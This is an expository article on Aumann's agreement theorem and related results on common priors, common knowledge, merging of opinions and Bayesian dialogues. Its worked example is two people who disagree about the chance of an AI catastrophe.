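# Agreement theorems and whether private information can sustain persistent disagreement

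## Before 1976: priors, evidence and the question of rational disagreement

Agreement theorems are results in probability theory and game theory about people who hold different information and learn something about one another's beliefs. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved the first in 1976. He showed that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those current probabilities must be equal, even if they are based on different evidence. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since extended the result, challenged its assumptions and run experiments to see how closely real people match it. The theorems suggest that private information explains less persistent disagreement than people often think.

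In an invented case, two people who both follow artificial intelligence closely estimate how likely it is that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Ruth, who works at an AI company, says 40%. Paul, who works outside the industry, says 4%. When Paul asks for her reasons, Ruth answers that she has seen things she cannot show him. Their different evidence can fully explain how the gap arose, but it is much less clear that it can explain a gap that remains after each has taken the other's estimate into account.

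### Priors, posteriors and states of the world

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. The prior is the credence the person would have before taking account of some evidence, and the posterior is their credence afterwards. Conditioning turns the prior into the posterior by removing every possibility the evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one.

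Ruth might start with a 10% prior for a catastrophe, then privately learn that an internal safety test had an alarming result. She thinks such a result had a 60% chance of occurring if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, is therefore 6. Her prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 6 gives 6 to 9, or a credence of 40%. A ratio of 1 would have left her credence unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would have lowered it.

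A square divided into four cells can show the same calculation. Each cell is a state of the world, a complete description of everything that matters to the question. The catastrophe happens in the left column but not in the right. The test is alarming in the top row and reassuring in the bottom row. Of 100 points of prior probability, 6 are at top left, 4 at bottom left, 9 at top right and 81 at bottom right. Ruth knows the test result but not whether the catastrophe will happen, so she can tell the rows apart but not the columns. Her information partition, the division of the states into groups whose members she cannot tell apart, consists of the two rows. In the top row, 6 of the 15 points are on catastrophe, which gives her credence of 40%. In the bottom row, it would have been 4 of 85, a little under 5%. Someone who knows nothing about the test has a single group containing all four cells,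 and a credence of 10%.

Suppose for now that Paul doesn't have the information that brought him down to 4%. Ruth tells him her credence is 40% but doesn't mention the test. If Paul knows the square and trusts her to be honest and to condition correctly, he can rule out the bottom row, because there she would have given a different number. His own credence then becomes 40%. The square is so small that he can also work out her secret, but he doesn't need to. If there were a thousand possible secrets and fifty of them would have led Ruth to 40%, he would learn only that she holds one of the fifty, and 40% would still be the right credence for him.

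### Evidence that cannot be passed on

Private information is evidence that one party has and the other lacks. Much of it could be shared in conversation but hasn't been yet. Unshareable evidence is evidence whose content cannot or may not be passed on. A contract or law may forbid sharing it, publishing it may be dangerous, or language may be inadequate to convey it. Dietrich's *Bayesian Group Belief* (2008) describes a juror who notices a suspicious smile on a defendant's face when the other jurors don't know what a suspicious smile would look like. Other evidence is so detailed that even the person who obtains it had no prior probability for it.

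With both kinds of evidence, the holder can still state the resulting credence, and this similarity matters for agreement. Someone who must stay silent about a test may still be free to give a percentage, and the juror who cannot describe the smile can still say "80% guilty".

If Ruth shares only her number, Paul can't check how she weighed the evidence. With the test report in hand, he might decide that the likelihood ratio was nearer 2 than 6. Otherwise he has to accept her weighing or discount it without seeing the report. Dietrich makes acceptance an explicit axiom of his model: the group adopts each member's own view of how probable that member's evidence is under each hypothesis. One can reasonably reject the axiom, but the disagreement is then about how well Ruth reads test reports, and her private information no longer explains it.

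It also matters who knows that a number has been stated. Suppose Paul reads Ruth's 40% in one printed survey and Ruth reads Paul's 4% in another. The numbers are mutual knowledge, since each person knows both, but Ruth doesn't know that Paul has seen hers. If they instead say the numbers aloud to each other, the numbers become common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on without end. David Lewis brought this idea into philosophy in *Convention* (1969), and the sociologist Morris Friedell defined it independently the same year. Neither was writing about probabilities, and Aumann later gave the set-theoretic definition that the agreement theorems rest on.

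### Harsanyi's doctrine

Besides trust, Paul's inference required that he know the 6, 4, 9 and 81, and that Ruth accept the same numbers. They needed a common prior, one shared by all parties, so that their credences differed only where their information differed. The economist John Harsanyi had made that assumption central to game theory a decade before Aumann, for reasons that had little to do with disagreement.

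*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) addresses an infinite regress of beliefs. In it, two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. What the first firm should charge depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, what it thinks the second expects about the first, what it thinks the second thinks the first expects, and so on. Modeling each level as a separate probability distribution over the distributions one level below is possible in principle but unworkable in practice.

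Harsanyi replaced the hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs with a single lottery. In his model, chance first draws all the players' "types", meaning their costs, resources and states of information, together from one basic probability distribution that every player knows. Each player then sees only their own type and conditions on it, so all the higher-order beliefs follow from that one distribution. Harsanyi called the players' beliefs "consistent" when they can all be derived by conditioning the same basic distribution on different private facts. He interpreted the basic distribution as the probabilities of an outside observer who has exactly the information common to all the players.

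Harsanyi's 1967 paper treats consistency mostly as a working assumption. He defended it the next year in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by `Bayesian' Players, Part III*, and the defence is more cautious than its reputation suggests. He showed that if a basic distribution exists, it is essentially unique, and he advised analysts to use a consistent model unless they have special reasons not to. He also allowed for games in which no such distribution exists, and the economist Reinhard Selten had given him a version of the model that covers such games. He planned a section on "spurious inconsistencies", in which one player revises his description of another's type, usually by adding attributes he had left out. Some apparent differences in priors may therefore be differences in information that the model does not yet include.

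Later writers turned the advice into a stricter principle, which they call the Harsanyi doctrine. *Fundamental Agreement*, a later attempt to give the doctrine a foundation, says that "differences in individuals' beliefs are to be attributed entirely to differences in information". For Ruth and Paul, this means that someone with only the facts they share would have one particular credence, and that private evidence fully explains how their own credences of 40% and 4% differ from it. In the 1960s the doctrine was mainly a convenience, though a very productive one. Economists did not seriously debate whether rational people must share a prior until the 1990s.

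### Different priors, shared evidence

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had approached disagreement from the opposite direction in 1962. They considered two people who start from different priors but have no private information, because both observe the same endless stream of data. They showed that the two people's opinions merge if one condition holds.

Let P and Q be the first and second person's probabilities over all possible infinite sequences of observations. Suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, so the first person has not ruled out anything the second thinks possible. (Q is then called absolutely continuous with respect to P.) Then, with probability one under Q, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero as they observe more of the sequence. For both people to expect this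 convergence, the condition has to hold in both directions.

The proof, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* goes through in full, tracks the probability that Q assigned in advance to the data seen so far, divided by the probability that P assigned to them. According to P, the expected next value of this ratio always equals its present value. A non-negative quantity with this property must eventually settle down, and according to Q this one settles above zero. At any moment, the gap between the two people's forecasts equals half the movement that P still expects in the ratio, divided by the ratio's present value, so the gap disappears once the ratio stops moving.

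QuantEcon illustrates the theorem with a coin. A sceptic initially gives heads a probability of 1/9 (about 11%), and an optimist gives it 8/9 (about 89%). Given their priors, after n flips with k heads the sceptic's probability for heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 9) and the optimist's is (k + 8)/(n + 9). These probabilities are 40% and 75% after 11 flips with 7 heads, and 60% and 67% after 91 flips with 59 heads. In a simulated run of 600 flips of a coin with a 65% chance of heads, their forecasts for the next flip end about one percentage point apart, but the largest gap between their probabilities over all future events is still 0.23, down from 0.99. (Strictly, a different theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias, because both people gave probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%.) If the sceptic had been *certain* that the chance of heads was 40% and the optimist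 certain that it was 60%, no number of flips would have changed either person's view, and the largest gap would have stayed at 1.

The theorem is reassuring about coins but helps Ruth and Paul little, because a catastrophe that either happens this century or doesn't provides no long run of repetitions, and the theorem sets no deadline for opinions to merge. It also requires that both of them see all the data, which Ruth says is impossible.

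Even fully shared evidence can push people apart in the short run. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) cite the US Senate hearing of September 2018 at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Beforehand, 42% of people in one poll were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22% were unsure, and the newly decided had divided between the two, with 73% of Democrats believing Ford and 74% of Republicans believing Kavanaugh. Freeborn and colleagues argue that such cases belie what the merging theorem promises. This goes a bit too far, since the theorem concerns an endless stream of data and the hearing provided one afternoon of testimony. Their other point is harder to answer. In models where people hold many connected beliefs, such as beliefs about the reliability of witnesses, the same evidence can bring two people's overall beliefs closer together while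 moving their credences on the question everybody cares about further apart.

### Averaging an opinion and learning from it

Statisticians and forecasters who needed a group answer by a particular date had more practical methods. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, the organisers circulate a summary of the answers, often with some of the reasons, and the experts revise. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity is meant to keep rank and eloquence from deciding the result. An expert with evidence that can't be shared can take part, but only by giving a number without reasons. If the answers converge, the procedure by itself cannot show whether the experts have learned from one another or just drifted towards the middle.

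The statistician Morris DeGroot modelled the drift mathematically in 1974. In his model, as Wolitzky (2022) describes it in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, everyone in a network repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions, using fixed weights. Suppose Ruth puts weight 3/4 on her own opinion and 1/4 on Paul's, while Paul weighs the two equally. Their opinions move from 40% and 4% to 31% and 22% after one round, then to 28.75% and 26.5% after two, and converge on 28%. Networks reach consensus under mild conditions, mainly that everyone is connected to everyone else through some chain of people who listen to one another.

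The 28% depends on the two opening numbers and the weights, but not on what led Ruth to her 40%. This is the flaw in averaging as a way of pooling information. Dietrich illustrates it with a group whose members all say 70%, so that any weighted average is also 70%. Suppose two people began at 50% and each moved up to 70% on separate evidence. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and someone with both pieces would be at about 84%. If both people had begun at 90% and come down to 70%, the two pieces together would warrant about 38%.

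For n people with a common prior p and stated credences π₁ to πₙ, the general rule is to multiply the credences for each hypothesis, divide by the prior for that hypothesis once for every person after the first, and rescale so that the results add up to one. The pooled credence is therefore proportional to π₁ × … × πₙ / pⁿ⁻¹. The formula doesn't include the evidence itself, so private information is given its full weight even if nobody has described it, or perhaps could describe it.

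Ruth and Paul's pooled credence depends heavily on their shared prior, whereas the simple average of their credences is 22% whatever the prior. If both began at 10%, her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6 and his a ratio of 3/8, and the pooled credence is 20%. If they began at 50%, both have seen evidence against a catastrophe, and the pooled credence is under 3%, lower than either of them said. If they began at 2%, both have seen evidence for it, and the pooled credence is about 58%.

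The rule requires the two bodies of evidence to be independent conditional on whether the catastrophe is coming. If Ruth's test report and Paul's reading both go back to the same experiment, multiplying counts that experiment twice. Dietrich has a more complicated formula for overlapping evidence. He grants that the classic methods, including averaging, suit a group whose members have all seen the same evidence but differ over how to interpret it.

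Treating another person's opinion as evidence was then a fairly new proposal, which Dietrich traces to work by Peter Morris in 1974. Paul conditions on Ruth's saying "40%" just as he would condition on a thermometer reading. To do that, he needs to know how likely she was to say it if a catastrophe is coming, and how likely if not. Dietrich objects that nobody can say where those likelihoods should come from. A common prior over states of the world can supply them. In the four-cell square, Ruth says "40%" throughout the top row and nowhere else, so under the prior she shares with Paul, the chance that she says it is 60% if the catastrophe is coming and 10% if it isn't.

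## 1976: Aumann's theorem

If Paul can treat Ruth's 40% as evidence, Ruth can treat his 4% as evidence too, and each can then react to the other's new number. In the early 1970s Robert Aumann was trying to work out whether such revisions must bring two people to the same probability. He left the question open in a 1974 paper on games whose players hold different probabilities for the same event, and found it hard even to state. He told the game theorist Sergiu Hart in *An interview with Robert Aumann* (2005) that the answer came to him at Stanford, just after he described the problem to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn. The definition, theorem and proof took up less than a page, and Aumann doubted they were worth publishing. Arrow, who didn't believe the result until he saw the proof, urged him to publish.

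In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event A are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal.

The theorem places no condition on what the two people have learned, and neither has to reveal any of it. If Ruth and Paul share a prior and their present credences are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if each has evidence that cannot be shared.

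### Common knowledge as a set of states

Informally, common knowledge requires an endless list of facts such as "Ruth knows that Paul knows that Ruth knows". Nobody can check them all, so Aumann replaced the list with a single condition on the two information partitions.

This example has eight states of the world. States 1 to 6 form a grid, with 1, 2 and 3 in the top row and 4, 5 and 6 below them. States 7 and 8 lie outside the grid. Ruth can tell the rows apart but not the columns, and she can't tell 7 from 8, so her groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. Paul can tell the columns apart but not the rows, and he can tell 7 from 8, so his groups are {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 6}, {7} and {8}.

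A person knows an event if it includes every state they think possible. Suppose the true state is 1, and Ruth thinks it could be 1, 2 or 3. If it were 3, Paul would think it could be 6. Ruth therefore doesn't know that Paul can rule out 6, even though they both can.

Each "knows that" in the informal list corresponds to one step from a state to any state in the same group. Ruth knows that Paul knows an event if every state reachable by one of her steps followed by one of his lies inside the event. The whole endless list holds if no chain of steps, however long, leads out of the event. Starting from state 1, chains reach all six states of the grid but never 7 or 8, so it is common knowledge that the state is in the grid, and nothing more precise is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes this search as "zigzagging" between the partitions in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement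 Theorem* (2015), an explanation he wrote for high-school students.

Aumann's own definition uses the meet of the two partitions. This is the finest partition in which every group is made up of whole groups of Ruth's and also of whole groups of Paul's. Here the meet has two groups, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. An event is common knowledge at a given state if it includes the whole of the meet's group around that state. (Terminology varies: Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, call the same partition the join.)

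The meet and the chains always give the same answer. If a chain from the true state reaches any state in one of Ruth's or Paul's groups, one more step reaches the rest of that group, so the set of reachable states is made up of whole groups for both of them. No smaller set containing the true state has this property, because a chain to any state left out must at some point step from inside the set to outside it, and the two states joined by that step belong to the same group, which the smaller set would split.

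Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove the equivalence for probability spaces of any size. They also mention an alternative definition that uses self-evident events. An event is self-evident to a person if they know it whenever it happens. A fact is common knowledge if an event has happened that is self-evident to both people and implies the fact. This version is the easiest to apply to real life. For example, a remark made across a table in front of two people who are both listening comes close to being self-evident to both.

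### The proof

Let M be the group of the meet that contains the true state, let P be the common prior, and let q₁ and q₂ be Ruth's and Paul's posteriors for the event A.

1. It is common knowledge that Ruth's posterior is q₁. By the definition, her posterior is therefore q₁ at every state in M, and not just at the true one.
2. M consists of whole groups of Ruth's, C₁ to Cₖ, which don't overlap.
3. Ruth's posterior in each group is the prior conditional on that group. So P(A and Cⱼ) / P(Cⱼ) = q₁, which means that P(A and Cⱼ) = q₁ × P(Cⱼ).
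4. Adding up these equations for all the groups gives P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M). Dividing by P(M) gives q₁ = P(A | M), the prior probability of A conditional on M.
5. M also consists of whole groups of Paul's. The same steps give q₂ = P(A | M), so q₁ = q₂.

(Every group must have a prior probability above zero, or the division in the third step would make no sense.)

The grid shows why unequal numbers are impossible. Suppose its six states are equally likely and Ruth would say 1/3 whichever row she was in. Then one of the three states in each row belongs to A, so A contains exactly two states. If Paul would say 1/2 whichever column he was in, then one of the two states in each column belongs to A, so A contains exactly three states. A can't contain both exactly two and exactly three states.

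The proof needs the common prior only in its last step, where P(A | M) has to be the same number for both people. Their priors could differ about everything else. Michael Frank Martin made this point in a comment on Aaronson's blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2026). He credited it to a computer-checkable version of the proof, whose files are in Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*. The weaker requirement probably doesn't help much in practice. For Ruth and Paul, P(A | M) is the credence of someone who knew only what is common knowledge between them, and two people with different outlooks on AI may well disagree about what that credence should be.

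### When each knows the other's number

Aumann gave an example to show that mutual knowledge of the posteriors isn't enough to guarantee agreement. There are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Ruth learns only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and Paul learns only whether it is in {a, b, c} or {d}. They each estimate the probability of the event {a, d}, and the true state is a.

| State | In the event? | Ruth's group | Ruth's posterior | Paul's group | Paul's posterior |
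|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (true) | yes | a, b | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| b | no | a, b | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| c | no | c, d | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| d | yes | c, d | 1/2 | d | 1 |

Ruth's posterior is 1/2 and Paul's is 1/3. Ruth knows Paul's posterior because it is 1/3 in both states she thinks possible. Paul knows Ruth's because it is 1/2 in every state. They have the same prior, neither has made a mistake, and each knows the other's posterior, but they still disagree.

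Paul doesn't know that Ruth knows his posterior. He can't rule out c. If the state were c, Ruth couldn't rule out d, where Paul would be certain of the event. So as far as Paul can tell, Ruth may think that his posterior could be 1. In terms of chains, one of Paul's steps leads from a to c and one of Ruth's leads from c to d, where Paul's posterior is 1 instead of 1/3.

The meet here has a single group containing all four states, and the prior probability of the event is 1/2. Ruth's posterior is common knowledge and equals 1/2, as the proof requires. Paul's posterior can differ from 1/2 because it is not common knowledge.

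Now suppose someone reliable tells Paul, "Ruth knows what your number is." That is true only in a and b, so he rules out c and his posterior rises to 1/2. This ends the disagreement, even though he has been told nothing about the event itself. When Ruth and Paul read each other's estimates in separate printed surveys, they may be in the position this example describes. If so, a gap between their published numbers is compatible with a common prior and perfect reasoning on both sides.

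### Two people with a coin

Aumann's other illustration uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people initially consider every possible bias equally likely, and each estimates the probability that the next toss will land heads. Someone who has seen k heads in n tosses will estimate it as (k + 1)/(n + 2).

First, each of them makes one toss in private. Ruth gets heads and revises her estimate to 2/3, while Paul gets tails and revises his to 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both then know of one head and one tail, so they revise their estimates to 1/2.

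Now suppose that each makes four tosses, and neither knows how many the other made. Ruth gets HHHT and Paul gets HTTT. Her answer is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3 and his is 1/3, as before. But each can now infer less from the other's number, since Paul's 1/3 could come from a single tail, one head in four tosses or two heads in seven. Aumann pointed out that each may therefore give the other's number less weight, so their answers can still differ after a first round of revisions, and they may need further rounds.

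Aumann didn't calculate the revisions, but we can if we also assume that both know each person was equally likely to get one toss or four. When Ruth hears "1/3", she calculates that a single toss was about 2.6 times as likely as four tosses to produce that answer. If Paul had one toss, their combined record is three heads in five, and her credence should be 4/7, or 57%. If he had four, it is four heads in eight, and her credence should be 50%. Weighing the two possibilities, she moves to 55%. By the same reasoning, Paul moves to 45%.

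They then state these new numbers. If Paul had tossed only once, he would have moved from 33% to 52% on hearing Ruth's first answer. Since he moved only to 45%, Ruth can tell that he had four tosses, and he can tell the same about her. Both then move to 50%, which is the right answer given all eight tosses, even though neither has described any of them.

How a person responds to other people's probabilities can show how much evidence lies behind their own, which the number alone does not show. If Ruth has good evidence that she can't share, she will change her probability less after hearing Paul's than someone with weak evidence would. Paul can take this as a sign that her evidence is good if he believes she is weighing his probability fairly and not just being stubborn.

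### Aumann's own reading

The theorem takes the common prior from Harsanyi's doctrine, and Aumann allowed that everyday disagreement might count as evidence against that doctrine. People who respect each other's opinions do openly disagree about probabilities. The theorem rules this out if they have a common prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, so one of these assumptions must be false, and the common prior is an obvious candidate.

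He did not consider this evidence conclusive, however. One person can respect another's intelligence and still suspect errors in how the other got from evidence to posterior. He meant systematic biases of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1974. If Paul thinks that people at AI companies tend to overrate alarming results, he will not accept Ruth's 40% as the result of correct conditioning.

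Both explanations attribute lasting disagreement to something other than private information. If Ruth and Paul have different priors, they could disagree even after reading all of each other's files. If they suspect each other of bias, their distrust of each other's reasoning sustains the disagreement, although secrecy makes the suspicion harder to test.

Aumann also defended a less visible assumption, that the two people know each other's partitions. He argued that this loses no generality, because a complete description of a state already includes what each person would learn in it. The argument is reasonable for coins, but it requires much more when Ruth's evidence is secret, since Paul must be able to list the kinds of thing she might have found out and say what credence each would have given her. The philosopher Harvey Lederman objects, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*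 (2015), that the usual reasons for the theorem's assumptions support them only at the actual state, not at every state in the model.

### Agreeing on a poor estimate

Two people can satisfy every condition of the theorem and agree on a probability that is far from the truth. Lehrer and Samet describe two firms, each of which is either profitable or losing money and knows only its own results. Each firm estimates the probability that both are in the same financial situation. The prior probability is 40% that both are profitable, 40% that both are losing money, and 10% for each of the two mixed cases.

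A profitable firm thinks there is an 80% chance that the other is profitable too, because the states in which it is profitable have a total prior probability of 50%, and the state in which both are profitable has 40%. A firm that is losing money likewise thinks there is an 80% chance that the other is losing money. In all four states, therefore, both firms give an 80% chance that their results match, and it is common knowledge that they do. If one is profitable and the other is losing money, they agree on 80% for a false claim. Repeating the number would never help, because each firm would give the same number whatever its own results. If each disclosed whether it was profitable, both would know whether their results matched.

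If Ruth and Paul exchanged only percentages and came to agree, their shared credence would be correct given what had become common knowledge between them, but it could still leave out evidence that would have changed both their minds.

### From conversation to common knowledge

Talking does not automatically meet the theorem's condition, which is common knowledge of what each person thinks now. When Ruth says "40%" and Paul says "4%", it becomes common knowledge, at best, what each of them thought *before* hearing the other, so their different opening statements don't violate the theorem. A violation would require that they still held 40% and 4% after taking everything into account, and that this too was common knowledge. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis answered the separate question of whether a long enough exchange must lead to common knowledge of equal posteriors,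 for models with finitely many states.

Even a plain public statement depends on background assumptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), a waiter spills gravy on a guest's evening gown and says, "It was my fault." Both of them already knew that, but by saying it he lets her know that he knows it. This works only if she understands him and thinks he is sincere, and if he knows that she will. Each higher level of knowledge needs another assumption of the same kind. Similarly, when Ruth says "40%", Paul has to take it as her considered credence, not as a figure chosen to alarm people, and Ruth has to know that he takes it that way.

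Aaronson notes that people usually lose track after three or four levels of "I know that you know". This may matter less than it seems, since an event that is self-evident to both people establishes every level at once, without anyone working through them. Honesty and sound reasoning are harder to make common knowledge, because claiming to have them proves very little. In 2026 a reader asked Aaronson whether two people who knew the theory could reach agreement about tomorrow's rain, an election or the future of AI just by following the procedure. He replied that they could certainly try, then listed the conditions and asked how often they hold in practice.

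## 1979 to 1986: agreement by exchanging probabilities, and the no-trade result

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis were students of Kenneth Arrow when they came across Aumann's paper in the summer of 1977. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they recall that at first they could not believe it. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), they proved that a long enough exchange of posteriors meets Aumann's condition of common knowledge. If two people share a prior and have finite information partitions, they reach the same posterior by taking turns stating their posteriors and revising them, however different their evidence.

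### How a Bayesian dialogue works

An exchange of this kind is called a Bayesian dialogue. Before it starts, Ruth and Paul both know the prior and both partitions, but neither knows which of the other's groups contains the true state.

1. Ruth states her posterior for the event.
2. Paul works out in which states she would have given a different number and removes them. Ruth can do the same calculation, so it is common knowledge that those states are gone.
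3. Paul conditions the prior on the states he still considers possible, and states his posterior.
4. Ruth removes the states in which Paul would have given a different number, conditions on the rest, and states her new posterior.
5. They carry on in turn until two statements in a row, one from each of them, remove nothing.

The dialogue must end because there are finitely many groups to remove. Ruth gives the same number at every state in a group, so any statement of hers that removes something removes at least one whole group. She can never remove the group containing the true state, so if she has n₁ groups, at most n₁ − 1 of her statements can remove something. The same is true of Paul and his n₂ groups. After the opening statement, a statement that removes nothing ends the exchange, because the other person has learned nothing since last speaking and can only repeat the same number. *Information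 and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) accordingly gives the limit as fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps.

At that point Ruth would announce her current posterior in every remaining state, and Paul would announce his. It is common knowledge that the true state is one of these, so both posteriors are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Such a dialogue can look odd, as in a small example with nine equally likely states. Ruth's groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Paul's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. They estimate the probability of the event {1, 5, 9}, and the true state is 1.

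| Statement | Speaker | Posterior | States removed | Posterior the speaker would have given there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | 1/3 | none | |
| 2 | Paul | 1/4 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | Ruth | 1/3 | 7, 8 | 0 |
| 4 | Paul | 1/4 | 5, 6 | 1/2 |
| 5 | Ruth | 1/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Paul | 1/3 | none | |

Paul reasons correctly throughout, although he seems unmoved by Ruth when he says 1/4 twice, before adopting the 1/3 she has repeated from the start. The first four statements remove only states that both of them had already ruled out privately, so they change only what each knows about the other's knowledge. Ruth's third "1/3" then excludes state 4, the one state that Paul thought possible and Ruth didn't.

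The example can be made as long as one likes. Take n² states, put Ruth's in groups of n and Paul's in groups of n + 1 with one state left over, and let the event contain state 1 and every (n + 1)th state after it. Ruth then says 1/n and Paul says 1/(n + 1) for n − 1 rounds before he agrees with her. With n = 2 this is Aumann's own four-state example, and with n = 10 they repeat themselves for nine rounds. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such examples exist for every n. Someone who heard a recording of the first eight rounds would probably conclude that both people were stubborn, and would be wrong. (Polemarchakis later showed that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could come from a Bayesian dialogue.)

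### Agreement without the evidence

Two people can pool their information directly, by telling each other their evidence, or indirectly, by stating only their posteriors. Both methods lead to agreement, but Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that they can lead to different probabilities.

Suppose Ruth and Paul each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether they rolled the same number. Before rolling, both give this a probability of 1/6. Ruth then rolls a six. Her credence is still 1/6, because Paul has one chance in six of matching her, and it would have been 1/6 whatever she had rolled. When she announces 1/6, Paul therefore learns nothing about her roll. He announces 1/6 too, for the same reason. Their posteriors are now equal and common knowledge, so the exchange ends with neither knowing any more about the other's roll. If Ruth had said "I rolled a six" instead, Paul would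 have known the answer at once. Lehrer and Samet's two firms, which agree on 80% whatever their results, also learn nothing from exchanging probabilities.

The outcome changes if the dice are very slightly biased, so that the chances of rolling 1 to 6 on each die are 16.2%, 16.4%, 16.6%, 16.8%, 16.9% and 17.1%. Ruth rolls a six and says that the chance of a match is 17.1%. She would say that only after rolling a six, so Paul knows what she rolled and answers either 100% or 0%. A bias too small for anyone to notice at a gaming table is therefore enough to make indirect pooling give the same result as direct pooling.

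The gap is rare in the sense that it would almost never occur if the prior were picked at random from all the possible priors. With probability 1, no two of Ruth's groups would give exactly the same posterior, so each number she might state would identify one group. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis concluded that, with probability 1, the process reaches the result of direct pooling in a single step. The long dialogues are rare for the same reason, since they occur only if Ruth's posterior is exactly 1/n in group after group.

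"Rare" here applies to priors chosen at random and probabilities stated with unlimited precision. It does not predict what happens in conversations, because people round. Suppose Ruth and Paul have the biased dice, both roll sixes, and both speak in whole percentages. Ruth says the chance of a match is 17%, as she would have after a three, four, five or six. Among those four rolls, the chance that hers was a six is about 25%, so Paul says 25%. He would have said the same after any of the four, and 0% after a one or a two. Ruth now also says 25%, and neither of them changes their answer again. If they had pooled their information directly, they would have reached 100%. They would also have stopped at 25% if she had rolled a three and he had rolled a five.

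Stating a precise probability can also reveal secret evidence. If every possible secret leads to a different posterior, a listener who knows the prior and hears enough decimal places can work out the secret from the number. Ruth could protect hers by rounding, but Paul would then learn less. In practice, nobody has a table of everything she might have found out and the posterior each finding would produce, so her "40%" doesn't reveal her secret. For the same reason, Paul can't learn as much from it as he could with such a table.

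Pooling information indirectly, by exchanging probabilities, works especially poorly when the evidence overlaps. Suppose Ruth and Paul both give a claim a prior of 50%, and there are two test reports on it, each independently correct 80% of the time. Each of them reads one report, picked at random, without knowing which one the other read. Both reports support the claim, so Ruth and Paul both arrive at 80%. When Paul hears Ruth's number, he learns that her report supported the claim, but not whether it was the same report he read. Allowing for both possibilities, he moves to 86%, and Ruth does the same. If they had told each other which report they read, they would have stayed at 80% if it was the same one and moved to 94% if they had read different ones.

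Their 86% is a compromise between two possibilities. Either person could have settled which was true by saying "Mine was the March report," without disclosing what the report contains. Someone who can't share her evidence may well be free to say where it came from.

### Bell curves, infinite models and published averages

The economist Michael Bacharach had already studied Bayesian dialogues in 1979, for information that follows the normal distribution (the bell curve). In a simple case, Ruth and Paul are estimating a number of years, and both start from a prior centred on 30. Each makes one private reading with an independent error that is typically as large as the uncertainty in the prior, so each should take the midpoint of the prior and the reading. Ruth's reading is 12, so her estimate is 21. Paul's is 42, so his is 36. When Ruth says "21", Paul can work out her reading and average 30,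 12 and 42 to get 28, so one exchange pools all their information. If he didn't know how accurate her reading was, he couldn't work it out from her estimate. Aumann's two people had the same problem with coins they had tossed an unknown number of times.

With infinitely many states, the counting argument fails because there may always be another state to remove. Lars Nielsen's 1984 result, as Pawlowitsch and colleagues describe it, covers arbitrary probability spaces, including infinite ones. If whatever either person knows about the quantity eventually reaches the other, their posteriors converge to the same value with probability 1, though they may not be exactly equal after any finite number of rounds. As in the proof that opinions merge, the credences must converge because each person's expected future credence equals their present one. Pawlowitsch and colleagues add a version for imperfect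 communication. If each person only approximately knows the other's posterior in the limit, their final posteriors are approximately equal.

*Learning to agree over large state spaces* (2021) describes two other extensions. It credits Jonathan Cave (1983) with a model of public communication over a more general state space, and Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki (1990) with the first dialogues in which more than two people communicate privately.

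In Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page's model, people see only a published summary statistic of everyone's probabilities. *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Aggregate Statistics* (1983), the working paper behind their 1986 *Econometrica* article, contains two results. First, if any number of people share a prior and a suitable statistic of their posteriors becomes common knowledge, then all their posteriors are equal. Second, if their partitions are also finite, repeatedly publishing the statistic and letting everyone revise makes it common knowledge in finitely many steps. The ordinary average meets the technical condition for a suitable statistic.

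A short argument shows that common knowledge of the average credence makes everyone's credence equal, even though many different sets of credences have the same average. Let M again be the group of the meet that contains the true state, and let q be the prior probability of the event given M. Each person's credence, averaged over all the states in M, is q. If someone's credence varies within M, it is higher on average in the states where the event happens than in M as a whole, because credences based on evidence tend to be higher when the event happens. So if even one person's credence varied, the published average would tend to be higher in those states too. But the average is common knowledge, so it is the same in every state of M. Therefore nobody's credence can vary within M, and everyone's must equal q.

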